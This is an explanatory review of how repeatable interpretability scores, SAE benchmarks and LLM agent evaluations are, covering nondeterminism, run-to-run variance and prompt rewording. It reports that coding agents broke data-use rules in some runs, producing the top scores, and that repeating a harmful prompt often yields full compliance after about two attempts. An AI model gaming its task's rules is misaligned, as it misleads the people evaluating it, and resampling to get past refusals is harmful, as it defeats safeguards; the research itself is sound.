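Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined how attributions change when a small language model is fine-tuned with different random seeds. They fine-tuned 200 copies for each task, each with its own seed, and kept copies with equivalent accuracy and texts that all of these copies labelled alike. Their attribution method involves no randomness, so any difference in attributions came from training.

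When one class always contained the name "John" and the other "James", the word scores were almost identical across copies. When the classes differed only in whether they contained "John", each copy's scores for texts without it had an average correlation of about 0.7 with the mean of the other copies' scores. These texts contain no word that marks their class, so the method has no particular word to highlight. All the copies classified the test texts perfectly in both cases, even when their word scores differed.

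*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranked words by the attention they received in ten copies of a language model with small random changes to the weights. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.64, and 88% of neighbouring word pairs swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That figure was only 14.5% when the copies differed through fine-tuning, so random changes to the weights may exaggerate the problem. The test covered ten sentences, and attention is only a rough guide to a word's influence.

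Both studies measure whether an explanation stays the same after a model is retrained or its weights are changed. A different ranking may then be correct, because two models can reach the same answer by relying on different words.

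## Do feature labels and quality scores hold up when they are produced again?

SAE features come without labels, so researchers generate them by autointerpretation and score their quality. They use the scores to find well-described features and to compare types of SAE. When they repeat the process, the average score over hundreds of features often barely changes, but individual features' scores can change so much that the new top ten shares almost no features with the old one.

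### From passages to a score

Van der Ben and colleagues used two LLMs. The first, the explainer, received ten short passages on which a feature is highly active and wrote a description of the feature. The second, the scorer, received the description and a set of passages without the activation strengths. The table shows how each of the four scores compares the scorer's answers with the feature's actual activity.

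| Score | What the scorer does | What the program computes | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature responds | Correlation between predicted and actual strengths | 0 |
| Detection | Separates ten passages that activate the feature from ten random ones | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | AUC | 0.5 |
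| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | Average precision | Share of passages that express the concept |

In detection, the scorer answers only yes or no. If it recognises seven of the ten activating passages and rejects six of the ten random ones, the AUC is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.65. One more correct answer adds 0.05.

To measure purity, the program sorts the passages by the feature's actual strength and checks whether those that express the concept come first. Suppose two of four passages express it. If they rank first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, it is (1/3 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.42.

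The choice of test passages affects all four scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If its active tokens were scattered independently, a random sample of 1,000 tokens would miss them all about 90% of the time, and a description that mentioned only Socrates would go untested. Choosing passages that activate the feature avoids this problem, but the score then depends on which of those passages the program picks.

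### Changing one step at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much each step affects the scores. They used SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Google's Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. They made four changes, one at a time:

- **Corpus:** they took the passages from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code on GitHub.
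- **Examples:** they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activate the feature most, and repeated this five times.
- **Explainer:** they gave the same ten passages to Gemini Flash and to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** they paraphrased each description three times and scored every version on the same passages.

The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

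| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affects simulation or detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could inflate the agreement, but the ICCs were still 0.80 and 0.87 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Changing the paraphraser affected purity more, lowering its ICC from 0.65 to 0.46.

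Fuzzing has a low ICC even when the meaning and the passages stay the same. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording. Another likely reason is that the average fuzzing score was only 0.51 to 0.57 in every condition, so most features scored near chance and differed little from one another.

### Why new examples change the scores so much

Simulation scoring has an ICC near zero when the examples are redrawn. The ICC estimates a share of variance, which cannot be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero because the formula subtracts the variation expected from noise. A negative ICC means that the study detected no reliability.

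In all five draws, for example, the explainer described one Pythia feature in nearly the same words, as responding to algebraic or mathematical expressions. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The variation in simulation scores must therefore come mainly from the passages used for scoring.

Averages over all features also varied between draws. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although independent draws for about 240 features should have produced nearly equal averages. The five averages for Apertus were similar to Pythia's and came in the same order. This suggests that something in the procedure shifted all the scores together, perhaps because each draw picked passages of the same rank for every feature.

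The form of ICC used for this experiment counts such a common shift as error, which explains the negative estimates. Reliability is still low when the shift is removed. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a consistency ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

Small samples may also add noise to the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as token-by-token prediction, but their published prompt asks for only one number per passage. If each score is a correlation over about ten passages, it would have a standard deviation of 0.33 for a description with no predictive value.

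Detection has a low ICC for a different reason. Its average was steady across draws, but the features had very similar scores, with a standard deviation of only about 0.05 to 0.06. The standard error of measurement for Pythia is about 0.05, or one passage in twenty, which is small in absolute terms but almost as large as the differences between features.

As a result, researchers cannot rely on a ranking of features from a single draw of examples. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples for Pythia, two lists of the ten features with the highest simulation scores shared fewer than one feature on average, about as many as two random lists would share. After paraphrasing, the lists shared about seven of ten features by simulation score and nine of ten by detection score. Someone who uses a single-draw ranking to pick the ten best-described features for a steering experiment is largely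 picking at random.

Checking whether the descriptions stay the same will not reveal the problem. Across redraws, the text embeddings of Pythia descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. This figure overstates how closely the descriptions agree. For one Apertus feature, the descriptions from different corpora ranged from titles and headings to assembly code, yet their similarity was still 0.81.

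### When disagreement between corpora is real

Some of the disagreement between descriptions from different corpora is legitimate, because features can behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature received the description "specific bacterial species" on the Pile and a description about computer viruses on GitHub code. The descriptions had simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79, so both worked well. The feature may respond to a broad idea of infection, with each corpus showing a different part of it.

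Another feature looks less coherent. On the Pile, its description mentioned products and services, but on Wikipedia it mentioned "disclosures, revelations, or directives", and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The feature could be specialised, it could respond to several unrelated things, or the Wikipedia passages may have been a poor sample.

The corpus experiment cannot separate these explanations, because changing the corpus also changes the passages. Its ICCs therefore reflect noise from the choice of examples as well as any real specialisation. That noise would also explain why scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4.

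These choices also matter when researchers compare types of SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues split the variance in scores between the four changes and the type of SAE, leaving out differences between features. For simulation on Pythia, the examples accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the SAE type for 2%. The SAE type's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%. The split is approximate because they did not test every combination, but it shows that a gap between two SAEs, measured with one corpus and one draw, may have little to do with the SAEs.

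### Whether people agree about descriptions

Human labelers seem to agree on whether a given description of a feature is plausible, though the evidence is limited to small studies. If they disagreed, an unstable LLM score might simply reflect a vague question.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated proposed interpretations of 40 SAE features, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a pass. They agreed on 92.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826. An automated score with the same cutoff matched one annotator on 38 features and the other on 37. On a second set of labels for the same features, the annotators agreed only 70.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.576.

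The sample was chosen to include features with low, middle and high automated scores, which makes passes and failures easier to tell apart than they would be among similar features. The sample is also small, so one changed decision would move the first kappa by about 0.06.

*C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce feature splitting and absorption, compares people with an LLM. Three annotators repeated the explaining and judging steps for 30 features, each making 450 predictions about whether a feature would be active. Their predictions matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and LLM scores was only 0.74.

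The raw match rate is weaker evidence when one answer is much more common than the other, because raters will often match by chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four text-annotation tasks where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Human coders agreed on more than 85% of the labels in these tasks, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.45.

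These figures show that people can agree on whether a description is plausible, and that LLM scores roughly follow human ones. None of them measures whether two people who read the same passages would write the same description. An LLM whose scores closely match human ones on one set of passages can still score the same feature differently on another set.

### Running a benchmark again on the same SAE

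Most researchers who compare SAEs look at averages over many features or tasks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few SAE features to recognise an attribute such as the language of a text. It uses five datasets.
- **sae-probes** is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier.
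- **Autointerpretation** labels 1,000 features and tests whether an LLM can predict from the labels which texts activate them, much like detection.
- **RAVEL** tests whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for instance with only male doctors, then switches off gender-related features and measures how much of the bias disappears.
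- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on the same released SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so all the variation is noise from the evaluation. In the table, "top 10" means the evaluation switched off ten features.

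| Evaluation | CV | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.3% | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerpretation | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
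| SCR, top 10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, top 500 | 2.8% | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP's CVs are high partly because its means are close to zero. The standard deviation was 0.010 with both ten and 500 features, but with ten features the mean was only 0.025, so the CV was 39%.

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score before a researcher who runs the evaluation once on each can conclude that the scores really differ. If the seed gives each score a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate $\sigma$, so he used the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Its 95% cutoff is 2.776, compared with 1.96 for a known $\sigma$. With $s$ as the estimate, the threshold is

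$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sae-probes with five features, $s$ is 0.002 and the threshold is about 0.008. If one SAE scores 0.800 and another 0.805, the gap of 0.005 is too small to show that the second is better.

Averaging lowers the threshold to about $2.3s$ with three runs per SAE and $1.5s$ with five, according to Chanin's formula for averages. Chanin reports $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, but these values don't follow from the formula and would make small gaps look more reliable than they are. The noise also differed by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so the thresholds in the table are only a guide for other SAEs.

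### Whether a better score means a better training method

Even a gap above the threshold shows only that two particular SAEs differ. To compare two ways of training SAEs, a researcher must also account for the training seed, which changes the features. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, with three seeds each. He scored every SAE at nine points during training and divided the variance in each score into three parts.

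| Score | Variant | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Autointerpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, top 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. It exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 real scores, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction or of how many features were active. For sparse probing with one feature, the training seed mattered about 14 times as much as the variant. A researcher who has only one SAE per variant could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

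For nine scores, including SCR with ten features, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. This is weak evidence on its own, because picking winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time. The shares are also rough, since they are based on only three seeds. The last column includes real improvement during training, so it overstates the noise for scores that rise steadily.

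The four variants were deliberately similar. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed more, the scores were much more consistent about which was best. SAEBench can therefore detect large differences, but researchers often use it to choose between small design changes, where it is least reliable.

### Two evaluations that Chanin rejects

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. At its usual setting of ten features, SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs.

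He then tested the scores on artificial data with 16,384 known features, where he could calculate how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered the true feature directions. Across these SAEs, TPP with ten features had a rank correlation of −0.03 with true recovery. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten features but −0.64 with 500 features, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with ten features, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

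TPP with 500 features is fairly reliable by two measures. Its CV across evaluation seeds was only 2.8%, and the same variant won with all three training seeds. But it still gives higher scores to SAEs with less training, a problem separate from noise.

Autointerpretation also has a validity problem, because a good score is evidence about what activates a feature but not about what the feature does when someone uses it for steering. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each feature detected one thing and wrote another into the reconstruction. The average autointerpretation score stayed at 0.790, because the method only checks when a feature is active. An SAE with a random encoder still scored 0.694.

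### Stable averages of unstable scores

Chanin's average autointerpretation score varied by only 0.5%, whereas van der Ben and colleagues found that individual features' scores could be almost unrepeatable. Both can be true because independent errors cancel in an average. If one feature's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while another's falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the average stays at 0.7 even though their ranking has reversed.

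For $n$ features whose scores have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When Chanin repeated the evaluation on the same 1,000 features, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs. The error of an average over 1,000 features is about 32 times smaller than that of a single score, so this is consistent with individual scores moving by about 0.06 from one run to the next.

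Both effects appear in van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores, the closest of the four to the autointerpretation score in SAEBench. For Apertus, the average score barely changed across the five redraws (0.599 to 0.604, a CV of about 0.3%), but the scores of individual features showed almost no agreement (an ICC of 0.07).

Averaging across features does not reduce an error that shifts all their scores in the same direction. The simulation scores changed together from draw to draw, so their average was also unstable. A small CV for one kind of autointerpretation score therefore does not show that the average of another kind is reliable.

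An average can also give too little weight to the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang measured how much of an SAE's total activation comes from its ten most frequently active features, out of thousands. The median share across SAEs was 7.8%, and in some SAEs the share exceeded 30%. They also found that the features contributing most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Poor descriptions of ten dominant features would barely change a plain average over thousands.

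An average score may be enough to compare two very different SAEs. But a safety team that wants to monitor one feature for deception needs that feature's own score to be repeatable, and a stable average is no evidence that it is.

### Two dictionaries, two tokens

Researchers can avoid descriptions by switching off a feature and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions change. A feature may be active on hundreds of tokens, so the evaluator has to choose where to switch it off, and usually picks the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE, because another SAE assigns different activation strengths to the same text.

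Suppose two SAEs both have a feature for legal language. In one, the feature is most active on "plaintiff" in a court report, and in the other on "hereby" in a contract. Switching each feature off there might change the model's predictions a lot after "plaintiff" and very little after "hereby". The evaluator would then conclude that the two features have different effects, even if they would have the same effect at the same token.

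Noël trained six SAEs on each of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model's six SAEs started from the same weights, so that a feature with a given number would mean roughly the same thing in each, and differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate. On average, only 13.9% of features on Gemma 2 and 11.3% on Gemma 3 had the same top token in two SAEs. The Gemma 2 figure was still about four times the chance level of 3.5%.

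Noël then measured each feature's effect at each SAE's preferred tokens and at tokens shared by all six SAEs. With preferred tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular features made up 7.6% of the variance on Gemma 2 and 11.9% on Gemma 3. With shared tokens, it was undetectable on Gemma 2 and 2.4% on Gemma 3. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens.

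The result depends somewhat on how the shared tokens are chosen. A second rule, which did not favour tokens where all six SAEs responded strongly, left 6.3% on Gemma 3. The comparison covers only features that were active at common tokens in all six SAEs, 93 on Gemma 2 and 53 on Gemma 3. Agreement on the top token for Gemma 2 fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the corpus grew sixteenfold, because there were more tokens to choose from.

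These SAEs had seen only 12 million tokens, so the disagreement might have come from too little training. Noël therefore compared six fully trained dictionaries that Google had released for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, pairing features with similar decoder directions. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, 30% to 48% of the matched features had the same top token. An evaluator who follows the usual practice with two of these dictionaries will therefore measure more than half of the matched features at different tokens. Even features with nearly identical directions had the same top token only 52% and 60% of the time in the two pairs of dictionaries he examined more closely.

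## Does a model get the same result when an evaluation is run again or reworded?

A model usually does not get exactly the same result. On a benchmark of several hundred tasks, an agent's overall score typically moves by one or two percentage points from run to run, while many individual tasks switch between success and failure. Rewording can have larger effects, but these vary widely between models and tasks.

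### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

An LLM writes one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but often it does not. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts five times to two small models at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

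The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the program picks.

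Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changes in the order of additions to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it groups the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can control. The lab disagrees with the many engineers who assume that the order changes because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, since the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave an identical result 1,000 times in a row. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, the lab ran a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. After it made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were the same.

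Fixing the seed does not solve this problem because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not rounding. Storing numbers with more digits makes differences rarer, though *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it cannot guarantee identical results.

Agents' scores also depend on the computers that run their commands. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the most and least generous levels. Providing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious crashes, while larger amounts helped agents solve tasks they had failed before. Only the crashes are noise, because the later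 gains reflect what an agent can do with more resources. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that infrastructure problems also led OpenAI to evaluate its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of one benchmark's 500 tasks.

In long tasks, a small early difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs in which the same agent, at temperature 0, had to add a method to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded. This does not prove that the first differing word caused the failure, because later steps could also vary.

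Setting the temperature to 0 delays this drift but doesn't prevent it. For one of the agents, the first difference appeared at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0.

### How much a benchmark score varies

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each agent's solution. They ran each model with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

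The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, so a reported gain of that size can easily be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation, which was higher in four of the six comparisons. Temperature 0 also lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold. A team that chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a weaker version of the agent without gaining precision.

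The number of runs needed to detect a real gain follows from the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the size of the gain $\delta$:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so with $\sigma = 1.5$, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

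### Steady averages and changing items

The spread of the overall score depends on how predictable each task is. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task $i$ in one attempt. If the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of a score over $N$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variance between runs. Suppose that out of 500 tasks the agent always solves 200, never solves another 200 and solves the remaining 100 half the time. The variance in the number of tasks solved is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, its average score would be the same but the standard deviation would be 2.2 points.

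Bjarnason and colleagues' figures can be used to check this formula. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The other 37.4% had mixed results. If $q = p(1-p)$, the chance of mixed results in five attempts is $5q(1-q)$. Since $q$ cannot exceed 0.25, a mixed share of 37.4% implies an average $q$ between 0.075 and 0.100. The formula then predicts a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, close to the measured 1.5. For a second model, Devstral-2, it predicts 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the measured value was 1.1. Independent changes in the results of individual tasks can thus explain nearly all of the variation in these two cases.

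Most of these changes cancel out, as they do in averages over SAE features. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview would disagree on about 75 to 100 of the 500 tasks, but the total number solved typically changes by only 9 or 10, or about 2 percentage points.

*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, in which a quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed the benchmark's formal check in some runs and failed it in others. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but that alone would not make the index this steady, since a plain pass rate with so many changing scenarios would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The index's other components probably dampen the changes.

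### The choice of tasks

Repeating an evaluation shows how much the score varies on the same tasks. It gives no protection against an unrepresentative set of tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty for $N$ tasks with $R$ runs each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

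Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of success probabilities across tasks, and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. More runs shrink only the second term.

DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Run-to-run noise in that score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the choice of tasks adds about the same, and together they come to 2.1. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run part to about 0.5, but the total only falls to 1.6. The choice of tasks matters for judging whether a new agent is better at fixing software in general, but not for judging whether it does better on these 500 tasks.

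Zhou and colleagues measured both sources for 16 models on 99 short programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repeating the runs could remove little noise. Even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. By the same formula, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for DeepSWE-preview on its longer tasks by about 29%.

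Treating each model's 495 runs as independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for claims about new problems, and twice as wide as it should be for claims about these 99 problems. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking. These figures apply to a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably add noise.

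### Repeated runs of 2026 models

More capable models' results still vary between runs. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 32 web applications and extend each one through a series of requests. They ran the benchmark three times with seven Anthropic and OpenAI models. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
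| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The gap of 0.001 between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 is far too small to rank them. Fable 5 looks the steadiest, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the 95% interval extends to about six times the estimate.

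Other benchmarks report similar variation, also from three runs per model. In *GateTruth* (2026), which covers 60 hardware-design tasks, the standard deviations were 1.85 points for Opus, 2.53 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Haiku. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), the standard deviations for eleven models that read engineering drawings ranged from 0.31 to 3.03 points.

A few tasks can cause most of the variation between runs. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports five runs of Astra Max, one of the benchmark's 13 configurations, on the same 29 scientific tasks. The standard deviation was 0.150 between runs of the same task and 0.219 between task averages, giving an ICC of about 0.66 for a single run. Four tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs.

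A team that uses an agent for only one task can't average its results over other tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of an agent with an open-weight model, ran each pairing 52 times, and scored the resulting programs by AUC. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six averages. In comparisons based on three runs of each pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

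In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the rules on which data its program could use, and those ten runs included the seven highest scores. An evaluator who ran one pairing once would most likely have seen no violation.

### Refusals that change from sample to sample

Safety tests often send each harmful prompt once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed at least once, first across the five seeds at each temperature and then across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature.

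| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because 20 samples offer more chances for a change than five do. A prompt with a 3% chance of an unusual label on each sample would show a change in about 14% of five-sample tests and 46% of 20-sample tests. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable.

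Many changes are also mild, moving only to or from partial compliance. With three labels (compliance, partial compliance and refusal), the flip rate averaged 24.9% across the four models and all 20 settings. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. Some of the remaining changes come from the judge, which occasionally gave identical responses different labels.

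A single sample usually gives the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the majority of all 20 samples 92.5% of the time. It matched the majority of five seeds run at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement with an independent verdict because each sample also counts towards the majority.

The overall refusal rate is much steadier than the labels on individual prompts. At temperature 1, Llama 3.1 8B's label changed across five seeds on 23.6% of prompts. By the calculation used for coding tasks, its refusal rate over all 876 prompts would still have a standard deviation below 1 percentage point. That is precise enough to compare two models' average refusal rates, but it doesn't show that a model will keep refusing a particular request.

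An attacker can send the same prompt several times. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied fully at least once in 20 samples. For the median combination in that group, an attacker would need about two attempts on average. A test with one sample per prompt estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, which can be far lower than the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

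All four models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and Larsen leaves open whether larger or closed models behave differently. The flip rates should therefore not be assumed to apply to the frontier models of late 2026. The prompts were also plain requests, and jailbreaks may produce a different pattern.

### Rewording the task

Early work found that small changes to a prompt could have large effects on accuracy. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to formatting, such as spacing, separators and the order of options, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites work on mathematics benchmarks in which new names, numbers or phrasing lowered performance by up to 10%.

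Rigid answer matching can make a model's score depend on the prompt's wording even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a scoring program accepts only "Answer: B". One version of the prompt produces that reply, and another produces "The correct option is (B)". The program marks the second reply wrong, so the model appears unable to answer under that prompt. An evaluator can test for this by rescoring the same replies with a grader that recognises equivalent answers. If the gap between the prompts closes, the matching rule caused it. However, a flexible grader can introduce other errors.

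When automated tests grade a coding agent's finished code, answer matching cannot explain changes in its score. Mahmud and colleagues kept the task description the same and rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by swapping the branches of a condition or renaming variables. They used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted the original version of a task 20 times and 20 rewritten versions once each, so the researchers could separate the effect of rewriting from the normal variation between runs.

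Success rates fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest average drop, 6.7 points, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. The models' ranking by success rate hardly changed. Robustness depended on the scaffold as well as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one scaffold and 5.5 with the other.

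Scores on single tasks changed by as much as 55 points when the code was rewritten, in one case for the better. These changes are weak evidence of sensitivity to rewriting, because 20 attempts per condition can reliably detect only changes of about 25 points or more. Of 432 single-task comparisons, 14 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone could produce up to about 22. Some rewrites also made the task harder by adding unused code that contained keywords from the problem description, so the average drops reflect more than a reaction to style.

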